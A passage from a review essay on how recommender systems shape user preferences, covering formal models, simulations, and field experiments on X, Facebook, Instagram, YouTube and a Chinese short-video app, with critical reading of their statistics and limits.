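The system must also infer the user's initial preferences, but it can do so only by showing items, which changes those preferences. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the user's reactions contain enough information to recover the initial preferences, at least locally, if the items shown cover every dimension of taste. They leave a practical method for noisy reactions to future work. Because their approach treats initial preferences as the standard, it would preserve a taste that an earlier recommender had induced and counteract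 a change the user had good reason to make.

### Amplification in a common type of recommender

Facebook researchers studied a similar loop with a more realistic system in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021). Like many recommenders, the system uses matrix factorization, which represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers learned from past reactions, and combines the two lists into a score. The researchers assume that users drift slightly toward recommended items that suit them and away from those that don't. A parameter β controls how strongly the system favours high-scoring items, from spreading its choices at low β to behaving like an ordinary ranked list at high β.

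They find that even mild drift leaves no fixed point unless someone intervenes. The probability that the user likes an item climbs toward 1 if the item's score is positive and falls toward 0 otherwise, faster in both cases when β is high. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, users' preferences can settle because their arrows have a fixed length, but here a preference can always get stronger. In the simulations, a user with some initial affinity for a type of problematic content saw more and more of it, even if it made up only a small part of what was available.

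The researchers also ran a field test on a large video recommender. They lowered the ranking of videos with borderline nudity for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. Those users saw fewer such videos, and their overall engagement rose by 2 percent. This is good evidence that the system had been showing them more of these videos than was useful even for increasing engagement. It is much weaker evidence that the users' preferences had shifted. The system might instead have misestimated tastes that had stayed the same, and the reported results don't include a measure of preference that could distinguish these explanations.

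Other studies have found less amplification from the same family of algorithms. *Crank up the volume* (2019) compared the share of action films in users' histories with the share in their recommendations. None of three matrix-factorization methods significantly increased that share, and two reduced it. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) looked at items carrying content warnings, such as blood and gore. On both of its datasets, a matrix-factorization method amplified this content least, and one such method recommended fewer items with warnings than users' histories contained. Recommending the most popular items produced the most amplification on one dataset, and recommending items at random produced the most on the other.

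These comparisons set recommendations against past behaviour at a single point in time and don't include users changing in response. They don't contradict the Facebook model, which covers many rounds of mutual influence. But they suggest that the algorithm doesn't always start the amplification. In the model, much of the amplification comes from the assumption that people drift toward what they see and like.

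### How much depends on the assumptions

All of these models assume positive reinforcement, meaning that enjoying something makes a person like it more. The opposite assumption reverses the results. If each play of a song made the next one slightly less appealing, interest would return toward the middle, as it does for the items with negative δ in Jiang and colleagues' simulation. People do get bored, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that highly personalized recommendations bore users quickly.

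The models also leave out everything else in a person's life. Friends, teachers, work and simple forgetting have no effect on taste, so nothing opposes the recommender. A small addition to Jiang and colleagues' model shows how much this matters. Suppose these other influences remove 0.2 percent of the user's interest at every step, whether or not the system shows the item. For an item with δ = 0.01 that the system shows every time:

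average change = 0.01 × (2 × P(click) − 1) − 0.002 × μ

Interest no longer grows or falls without limit. It settles near +4.9, where the user clicks 99 percent of the time, or near −4.9, where the user clicks less than 1 percent of the time. Which one it reaches still depends on early responses, so there is still path dependence. If the outside pull exceeds 0.5 percent per step, both extremes disappear and interest always returns to zero.

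With the weaker pull, the outcome depends on the recommender. A random recommender shows the item only one time in twenty, too seldom to overcome a pull of 0.2 percent, so interest fades back to zero. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the user determines whether degeneration happens and the recommender can only change its speed. That conclusion holds when nothing else acts on the user, but with even a modest outside influence, one recommender can lock in a taste that would have faded under another.

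The models show that a self-confirming taste is possible and that a user's satisfaction is no evidence against one. They don't show how common such tastes are, because that depends on whether reinforcement is stronger than boredom and outside influence in real people. Jiang and colleagues note as a limitation that interests are hidden, and any test would need a reliable proxy for them. Clicks are an imperfect proxy, and Dean and Morgenstern suggest that future versions of their model separate observed behaviour from true preferences.

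### Individual and collective diversity in recent simulations

Newer simulations start from records of what people bought or listened to. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. For each simulated purchase, the customer followed a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. They retrained the recommender every month for two simulated years.

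With higher adoption, individual customers spread their purchases more evenly over the things they bought. The Gini coefficient of individual purchases fell by between 11 and 35 percent, depending on the algorithm. But for most algorithms, purchases across the whole population became more concentrated on a few popular products. The average overlap between two customers' purchases also depended heavily on the algorithm. It rose by up to 110 percent with LightGCN and fell by up to 33 percent with NeuMF, which was also the most accurate.

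*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, tested eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music service Last.fm, tracking diversity month by month. Individual diversity fell over time at every adoption rate. Customers who relied more on recommendations started out with more diverse consumption, but theirs narrowed too. The paper therefore calls the apparent gain in individual diversity illusory.

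That verdict overstates what the recommender caused. Consumption narrowed even at an adoption rate of zero, when there were no recommendations. One reason is probably the simulation's rule for independent choices, which draws 40 percent of the options from the customer's own most frequent purchases and another 40 percent from the most popular items overall. Habit and popularity therefore reinforce themselves even without a recommender. The recommender's effect is the difference in consumption variety between adoption rates at the same date. By that measure, heavy use of recommendations left Last.fm listeners with more varied consumption than they would otherwise have had. On Amazon the effect was small and depended on the algorithm.

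The collective results differed by market. On Amazon, the Gini coefficient for the whole population with a recommender called SpectralCF was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. The overlap between customers more than doubled with each of three algorithms, including SpectralCF. On Last.fm, where 366 listeners chose among 9,254 artists, concentration changed much less, and overlap rose by about 15 percent at most.

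These simulations model only behaviour, with no separate variable for what people like. Still, with the same customers and the same starting data, LightGCN and NeuMF moved the population in opposite directions, which contradicts both the idea that recommenders always push individuals apart and the idea that they always make them alike.

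## The X feed experiment: switching the algorithm on and off

Unlike the simulations, a field experiment on X measured the opinions of real people using a working recommender. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report that turning the algorithm on moved people's political opinions to the right, but turning it off did not move them back. They think this is partly because people still see posts from accounts they started following while the algorithm was on. If they are right, an experiment that only turns an algorithm off can miss the influence it has already had.

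### Two experiments in one

In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The "For you" tab, the default, reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. Because any user could change tabs, Gauthier and colleagues didn't need X's cooperation. They registered the trial in May under the title *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes* (2023). From July to September, the polling company YouGov paid Americans who used X at least several times a month to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The surveys at the start and end were both completed by 4,965 people.

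Before the study, 76 percent of them used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so the random assignment produced two comparisons. Of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed. The difference between these two groups is the effect of switching the algorithm on. Of the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed, about half switched to the chronological one, which gives the effect of switching it off. In both comparisons, the alternative to the recommender is a newest-first list, like the list of new releases in Nora's example, rather than random recommendations.

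About 85 percent of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The figure was 89 percent among those who installed a browser extension that recorded their setting. The main results compare participants by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, which preserves the randomization but tends to understate any effect. Estimated effects for participants who complied were similar.

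The first survey covered party and feelings toward each party, but not the policy questions and news events behind the main findings. The experiment can therefore show that the feed caused a difference between the people who switched and the people who stayed, but not whether those who switched moved to the right over the summer or those who stayed moved to the left.

### Opinions moved, but party loyalty did not

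The table gives the results in percent, with differences in percentage points. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Effect of switching on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8 | 42.5 | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | 43.3 | 44.3 | +0.9 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | 23.4 | 22.4 | −1.0 |
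| Unfavourable view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | 41.0 | 40.2 | −0.8 |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | 80.5 | 78.9 | −1.6 |

The first row is about issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The second is about the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, which were prominent in the news that summer, and the third is about the Ukrainian president. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant.

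Testing many questions makes it likely that one will show an effect by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into a single index. Switching the algorithm on shifted the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, calls effects of this size small by the usual conventions. She adds that these effects emerged in only seven weeks, while many people have used algorithmic feeds for years.

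The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents. Democrats, who made up 46 percent of the sample, hardly changed. But the sample is too small to test this difference reliably, since only about 300 of the people who switched the algorithm on can have been Republicans or independents. Democrats' answers to the Trump question also had little room to change, because very few Democrats in either group considered the investigations unacceptable.

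Switching the algorithm on or off did not change partisanship or affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other party relative to one's own. The estimates on the combined measure were −0.004 standard deviations for switching on and 0.002 for switching off, both with narrow intervals. These estimates cover only 3,337 people, about the number of Democrats and Republicans in the sample, so they seem to leave out independents, who were in the group whose opinions shifted. The null result is good evidence that committed partisans did not change sides or become more hostile, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

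### How following could make the effect last

The algorithm first changes what people see. The researchers used the browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that a participant would see under each feed, then labeled them with a language model. Posts from news organizations fell from 27 percent of the chronological feed to 11 percent of the algorithmic one. Posts from political activists rose from 22 to 27 percent, and conservative posts from 15 to 17 percent. Liberal posts rose by only one percentage point but remained about twice as common as conservative ones, so the average feed became less liberal, though it still leaned liberal. The algorithm also selected far more popular posts, with a median of 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed.

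People then changed whom they followed. Among the 2,387 participants who let the researchers look up their accounts, those who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative political activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). They did not follow a larger number of liberal accounts or news outlets.

The last step is that users keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, even after switching it off. People who switched it off followed much the same kinds of accounts as people who kept it on. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so posts from conservative activists whom a user had found through the algorithm would still appear there.

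The Trump question shows why a switch-off experiment could then find no effect. Suppose that long-term users of the algorithm had once been at 19.6 percent, like the people who stayed on the chronological feed, and that the algorithm had raised them to about 23 percent. A researcher who later turns it off for half of them will compare 22.4 percent with 23.4 percent and find no significant difference. That comparison correctly estimates the effect of switching off for seven weeks, but it misses the earlier rise because both halves had already gone through it.

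Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same thing may have happened in an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which switched off the algorithm and found no political effects. They cautiously describe the continued follows as a mechanism that helps explain the results, whereas the summary in the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) presents them as the explanation. Widmer told Dolan that the team had not expected the effects to be so one-directional, which suggests that they worked out at least part of the explanation after seeing the result. The explanation may still be right, but the result that prompted it can't also count as an independent test of it.

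When the algorithm was switched off, people saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, but the overall share of conservative posts did not change significantly. Opinions may have stayed the same because the political balance of the feed hardly changed. This is consistent with the proposed mechanism, but also with the algorithm never having had much effect on these users' feeds.

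Switching the algorithm may also change the wider debate even if it has no effect on individual opinions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to the chronological feed in which users see only prominent accounts that they have retweeted before. In the simulation, engagement falls on average but spreads more evenly over those accounts, instead of concentrating on those that similar users favour.

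### Did the two groups differ from the start?

Random assignment allows fair estimates of the effects of switching the algorithm on and off, but not a fair comparison of the two effects, because participants had chosen their original feeds. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had usually switched to it themselves. They were slightly older, more often white and more often college graduates, and 73 percent used X for hard news, compared with 68 percent of those on the algorithmic feed.

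This allows a rival explanation of the asymmetry. People who accept the default feed may react very little to what appears in it, and less than people who care enough to change it. If so, the algorithm may never have affected most of its regular users, and switching it off had little effect because there was little to reverse.

Gauthier and colleagues test for this in two ways. First, they give more weight to the users on each feed who most resemble those on the other feed in age, education and other characteristics, and the asymmetry remains. Second, they use the first survey to predict who would have been on the chronological feed. People with a high predicted chance reacted no differently from people with a low one, so the measured characteristics do not seem to be responsible. Unmeasured characteristics could still be, and the researchers give autonomy and a desire for control as examples.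 Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raises the same possibility in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of reactions from four outside experts.

The levels in the table somewhat favour the original explanation. On all three opinion questions, the three groups that had used the algorithmic feed ended up close together, and the group that stayed on the chronological feed stood apart. We should see roughly this pattern if the algorithm shifts people once and the shift lasts. If default users don't react to feeds, there is no particular reason to expect it.

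But the long-term users differ from the others in many ways, so the similarity in levels could be a coincidence. If it isn't, seven weeks were enough to bring people to the level of users who may have had the algorithm for years. It would be surprising for an influence to work that fast and then stop, and such a pattern would give little support to the idea that longer exposure produces larger effects.

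Another possibility is that there is no real asymmetry, and that the switch-off comparison just missed an effect of the same size. This is unlikely, because the switch-off comparison had about three times as many people and is the more precise of the two. Its estimate for the overall index was 0.017 standard deviations, still in the conservative direction. From the published P value, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal of 0.12. The difference between the two results can be tested directly:

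departure from a full reversal = 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141

standard error ≈ √(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049

The departure is almost three times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. A small reversal is still possible, especially if the true effect of switching the algorithm on is near the bottom of its confidence interval.

The effect of switching the algorithm on is less certain. Its confidence intervals for policy priorities and the Trump investigations both begin less than one point above zero, and small-sample estimates that barely reach significance are more likely to be too high than too low. The result for the combined index is stronger (P = 0.004), so it is reasonable to be fairly confident that there was some effect but much less confident about its size.

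Dropout could also have distorted the results, since 22.7 percent of participants who had to change feeds left the study, compared with 20.9 percent of those who didn't. The researchers calculated Lee bounds, which give the largest and smallest effects possible under extreme assumptions about who left. They conclude that dropout does not account for the findings.

### The missing group: on, then off

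Nature Asia's press release *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) states that the effects persisted "even after users return to a chronological feed". Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, also writes in The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing* that the new following patterns lasted after people switched back. But no group in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off. The evidence that people gain new follows comes from participants who switched it on, while the evidence that people keep their follows comes from a different group, who switched it off.

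The browser extension provides the nearest substitute. It recorded both feeds, so the researchers could examine the chronological feed that users switched to the algorithm would have gone back to. Posts from conservative accounts were 9.0 percentage points more common in that feed than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting (95 percent interval 2.6 to 15.5), an increase of 60 percent. Posts from conservative activists were 6.1 points more common (1.0 to 11.3). The feeds had not differed in this way before the study began.

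This is direct evidence that the algorithm's effects persisted in a feed that doesn't use it. It does not show what people would have thought after some weeks of reading that feed. Also, only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and if they were typical of the sample, about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed.

In T-invariant's interview *Social Networks* (2026), Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, says they cannot claim to know how long the effect lasts. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that it could grow or fade.

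Gauthier and colleagues write of "initial exposure" to the algorithm, but many participants had probably been exposed to it before the summer of 2023. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find That X’s Algorithm Can Push Users to Lean More Conservative*, Twitter introduced an algorithmic feed in 2016, and the For you page became the default after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Some people on the chronological feed must have used the algorithm before and left it. If its influence always lasted, they would already have been affected, and switching it on again should have changed them less. Perhaps they had used it only briefly, the earlier version had a different effect, or the influence had faded.

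Gauthier and colleagues' data fit both of these possibilities, but a longer experiment could separate them. It would give chronological users the algorithm for seven weeks and then return them all to the chronological feed. Half would keep the accounts they had started following, and half would go back to their original lists. If opinions reverted only among users with their original lists, the new follows had been sustaining the change. If opinions lasted in both groups, people had changed in some way that no longer depended on the feed.

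### A follow list that asks for more

In Nora's example, a taste could outlast the recommender because she had saved playlists and followed artists while using it. The X experiment provides evidence that followed accounts can help a preference last in this way. After a user was switched to the algorithmic feed, the user's own list of followed accounts would include conservative activists. By the standard of revealed preference, this person wants those activists' posts, and a chronological feed would show them. The algorithmic feed would too, since followed accounts largely shape what it shows, as Gauthier and colleagues note from earlier research.

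This is most of a self-confirming pattern. The algorithm influenced what people saw, which led them to follow new accounts, and those follows now bring them more of the same content. In the models of the previous section, interest in an item could fade unless the recommender kept showing it. Here, the stored list of follows can keep supplying the content after the recommender is gone, and the list doesn't record which follows the algorithm prompted. The experiment did not test one link, whether posts from the new accounts kept people's opinions in place. People may have changed their minds first and followed the activists as a result.

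The algorithm increased the share of posts from liberal activists by 3.1 percentage points and from conservative activists by 2.8, but users chose to start following only the conservative ones. Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that this is an indirect sign that right-wing content was more engaging on X. She also said the study can't show whether the platform's owner made a deliberate political choice or a neutral system promoted whatever keeps people reading. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, prefers the second explanation in his comments to Science Media Centre Spain. He expects the same kind of ranking could favour other political positions elsewhere.

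The feed has also changed since 2023. According to Gizmodo, Musk says it is now "purely" AI-led. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports on later research in which Democrats were more affected. The political direction of the 2023 result may therefore not last, even if the role of follow lists persists.

Switching the algorithm on or off did not measurably change participants' well-being, so well-being gives no reason to prefer one outcome to the other. The researchers did not ask whether participants endorsed the opinions they ended up with, or would have endorsed them at the start.

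The depth of the change is also uncertain. As in the earlier burglary example, people who ranked crime higher may have changed only their belief about how common it is. The survey recorded their priorities and opinions but not their reasons. Party identity, which is closer to what Kanwal and Tran call commitments tied to identity, did not change among the people for whom the researchers measured it. A single system also moved some Republicans and independents in the same direction, while Democrats, nearly half the sample, mostly stayed where they were and could still disagree with them.

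## Experiments on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and reranked feeds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several experiments with outside academics during the 2020 US election, including the earlier one in which switching off the algorithm on both platforms had no political effect. These experiments had much larger samples than the X experiment, and participants' attitudes hardly changed. Later experiments slanted YouTube-style recommendations, moved hostile posts up and down on X, and promoted a few videos on a Chinese app. The last two did find effects, which helps narrow down why the others did not.

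### Three altered feeds in 2020

The experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with users who had agreed to take part. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users and gave some of them a newest-first feed instead of the default algorithm. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

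Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but lowered the ranking of everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. They had 23,377 participants, and the feed changed as follows:

| Source of posts | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposite leaning | 20.7% | 27.9% |
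| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

People partly compensated for the change. They saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to react to, comment on or share the ones they did see.

A third experiment removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, the experiment involved about 23,000 users and greatly reduced the political news they saw.

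None of the three had a significant effect on affective polarization. Cunningham (2023), reviewing the results on his website, points out that "no effect" here means an effect smaller than about 0.03 standard deviations. Among measures of attitudes and knowledge, he lists a change only in news knowledge, which fell by 0.07 standard deviations when reshares were removed. Nyhan and colleagues had eight main measures, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on any of the eight measures.

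These are precise results, but the political part of the change was small. The average participant saw 143 like-minded posts a day on the ordinary feed and 92 on the altered one. Political content made up about 7 percent of what a typical US user saw, so if the same share applied here, the change removed only three or four like-minded political posts a day:

(143 − 92) × 0.07 ≈ 3.6

Most of the eight measures were also better suited to detecting polarization than a drift in one direction, because they recorded how closely people's views matched their own side's. If everyone had moved slightly to the right, conservatives would have scored higher and liberals lower, and the average might have stayed the same. Nyhan and colleagues looked for different effects on liberals and conservatives and found none, which makes a large shift of this kind unlikely. But the X experiment did find this pattern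 on a small scale.

The researchers surveyed participants' attitudes while the altered feeds were still running, so the experiments couldn't show whether any effect would have lasted after the feeds returned to normal.

### The comparison feed changed too

Guess and colleagues concluded that algorithms may not be the root cause of rising polarization. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. These changes altered the default algorithm, which the experiment used as its comparison, partway through the study. The original article did not report this.

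Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after election day. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If we set the chronological share at 100, the algorithmic share was 59.1. Suppose that the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent drop and applied throughout the experiment. Without them, the algorithmic share would have been:

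59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 77.8

On these assumptions, the usual algorithm would still have shown people 22 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41 percent less. The real correction could be smaller, because the changes covered only part of the experiment, or larger, because a surge of election misinformation may have hidden some of the changes' effect. The two studies also define untrustworthy content differently.

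Science, which had published the experiment, later published a letter of reply from Guess and colleagues. Their original article had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

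The criticism mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. It matters less for the result on attitudes, but that result only covers a comparison between a chronological feed and an unusually cautious algorithm. The ordinary algorithm might have affected attitudes more.

### YouTube: what the system offers and what people choose

Many people fear that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to increasingly extreme videos. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) tested part of this in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, using real videos about gun control and the minimum wage on a website that imitates YouTube. Participants began with one video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Some got a balanced mix of recommendations, while others got mostly videos from the same side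 as the one they had just watched, a stronger slant than in YouTube's own recommendations.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their policy opinions. The 2023 paper reports three experiments with 7,851 participants. The version published in PNAS in 2025 reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, who watched for about 23 minutes.

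This design avoids one weakness of the Facebook experiments. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they note that increasing it might have a larger effect. Liu and colleagues did increase it and still found little. But their participants watched only briefly, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't rule out effects from years of viewing or on unusually susceptible people. A single session is also a poor test of whether a change in opinion lasts.

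To find out how much of people's partisan viewing comes from YouTube's own recommendations, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from each history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The other three followed fixed rules: play the top recommendation in the sidebar, play a random one from the sidebar, or play a random one from the homepage. The researchers calculated:

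user's preference = partisanship of the person's own path − partisanship of the rule-following path

Under all three rules, following the recommendations blindly led to less partisan videos than the person had watched, and the gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right content. Such people are rare, and the experiment included only 17 histories from the heaviest viewers.

The experiment cannot show that the measured "preference" was independent of the recommender. The users whose histories it used had already been exposed to YouTube's recommendations, which may have prompted some of their choices or helped form their tastes. The experiment gives good evidence that the system was not pushing far-right viewers further at that time, but little evidence about how they came to want those videos. It also covers only the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

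In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the bot had a history of 30 videos or 120. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long history.

So YouTube's model of a user can change quickly once the user's behaviour does. This is evidence against a strong self-confirming pattern in the sidebar, where old clicks keep producing the same recommendations. But the bots switched because the researchers had programmed them to. In the mathematical models described earlier, a recommender can change what people want so that they have no reason to switch. Bots have no tastes or opinions, so they can't be used to test this.

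### Moving hostile posts up and down

The Facebook experiments altered broad categories of content, most of it not political. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the posts they thought most likely to make people hostile. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X and whose feeds were at least 5 percent political. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which scored political posts on eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile.

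The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three. Its 1,256 participants were split between two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and people saw 91 percent fewer of them than the control group did. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the person's politics, and exposure rose by 23 percent.

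At the end, people rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95 percent interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers estimate that feelings between the parties in the US have changed by about this much in three years.

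Participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted (demand effects), since they had installed an extension and answered questions inside their feeds. But about three-quarters reported no change in their experience on X, and the others guessed changes that the researchers had not made.

Piccardi and colleagues gave the final survey the day after the experiment, and they say they do not know whether the effects would last. The effects on emotions may have been brief. People reported different levels of anger and sadness while scrolling, but there was no significant difference in the final survey.

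Adding a modest number of hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing nearly all of them. This could mean that adding such content does more than removing it, as Nyhan and colleagues suspected, but both estimates are too uncertain to support that comparison. The experiment does show that people who already used the algorithmic feed could still become warmer toward the other party within a week.

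### When the system is wrong about the user

All of these experiments tested whether people had changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which people's tastes may have stayed the same while the system's estimate of them was wrong. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps asked 28 celebrities to record videos, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. The paper analyzes what happened when the app promoted the videos to a randomly chosen tenth of its users.

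Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app added a fixed bonus b to the ranking score of these videos:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder, so nobody received more than one promoted video. The campaign lasted about a week. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of the users eligible for the bonus with 100,000 controls. About 18 percent of the eligible users received a reminder, as did 2 percent of the controls.

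Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent in the eligible group, and total use rose by 2.18 percent. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher than in the control group. No other experiment in this section measured human behaviour for weeks after the intervention ended.

Luo and colleagues think the app had underestimated many users' interest in celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them these videos, it had little data to correct the mistake and kept the same policy. The reminders provided new data. Users responded well, the system updated its estimate of their interests, and their feeds changed after the campaign ended.

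If this is right, the system's model, rather than the user's taste, was confirming itself before the campaign. In the earlier rating example, a prediction that was too low could persist in the same way, and to an observer the user would seem uninterested. One promoted video may have been enough to end the pattern, which suggests that some apparently stable preferences in recommender data only reflect gaps in that data.

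The main evidence for this explanation is that the mix of videos changed. Over the following eight weeks, games, anime and sports took up more of eligible users' feeds, and news, cars and books took up less. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain the most. But the changes were small. Games rose by about 4 percent of their original share, from roughly 3.9 to 4.1 percent of the feed, and celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6 percent of its original share.

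Luo and colleagues also consider whether the reminders worked as advertisements, making people want more celebrity content. To separate the two explanations, they break down what people watched:

share played = share recommended × rate at which people play what the system recommends

Both the recommended share and the playing rate changed. A change in the recommended share suggests that the system has learned something, but a change in the playing rate could come from the users. The playing rate rose in almost every category, which could mean that the recommendations matched people better or that people had become keener to watch. The campaign may also have got some people into the habit of watching late at night. If late-night feeds normally contain more games and fewer news videos, this would change the overall mix without the system correcting any mistake.

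The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93 percent among people who saw a reminder because of the bonus. That percentage is relative to the average user's late-night use, and people who open the app at 3 a.m. probably use it much more than average at night, which would make their own percentage increase smaller. Even so, the effect is surprisingly large for one short video.

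Predicting more accurately what people will watch doesn't necessarily mean understanding better what they want. The campaign was supposed to help people sleep, but it kept them on the app. We can't tell from usage figures whether they were glad of the extra videos or would rather have gone to bed.

### Why most effects on attitudes were small

Low statistical power is a poor explanation for the Facebook results. If answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the shift that Piccardi and colleagues found is about 0.1 standard deviations. The Facebook experiments could have detected an effect a third of that size. Power is a bigger problem in the YouTube study. Liu and colleagues say that academic experiments may not be able to detect effects of a realistic size.

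Political attitudes may also simply be stable. Nyhan and colleagues note that persuasion is difficult, especially during a presidential campaign, and that social media is a small part of most people's information. The participants' opinions about guns or the minimum wage may have rested on years of experience, so five videos would do little to change them. But feelings toward the other party changed within a week in 2024, also an election year, and some opinions on current events changed within seven weeks in the X experiment. Some attitudes are apparently more stable than others, and opinions on recent events may be easier to change than long-held ones.

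Short exposure probably matters, but it can't explain the pattern alone, since the Facebook experiments lasted much longer than the week in which Piccardi and colleagues found an effect. The choice of posts to change is a more likely explanation. Nyhan and colleagues showed people less of everything from like-minded sources, including posts about holidays and children, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile political posts and studied people who saw a lot of politics. Newest-first feeds change even more at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. For example, the newest-first feed in the Facebook experiment showed people more political content but less incivility.

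The remaining possibility is that the feeds had their effect before the experiments began, as the asymmetry between switching on and switching off in the X experiment suggests. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design cannot capture the effects of earlier Facebook use. They also found no difference between recent and long-standing users, which is some evidence against this explanation, but not strong evidence, because even recent users might have had enough exposure by 2020. The reranking experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation, at least for feelings toward the other party, because removing hostile posts from existing users' feeds reversed some of the hostility.

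None of these explanations rules out the others. The results fit best with feeds having small effects that depend on the type of content and attitude, but the experiments do not show how much these effects accumulate over years.

### What randomizing individuals cannot detect

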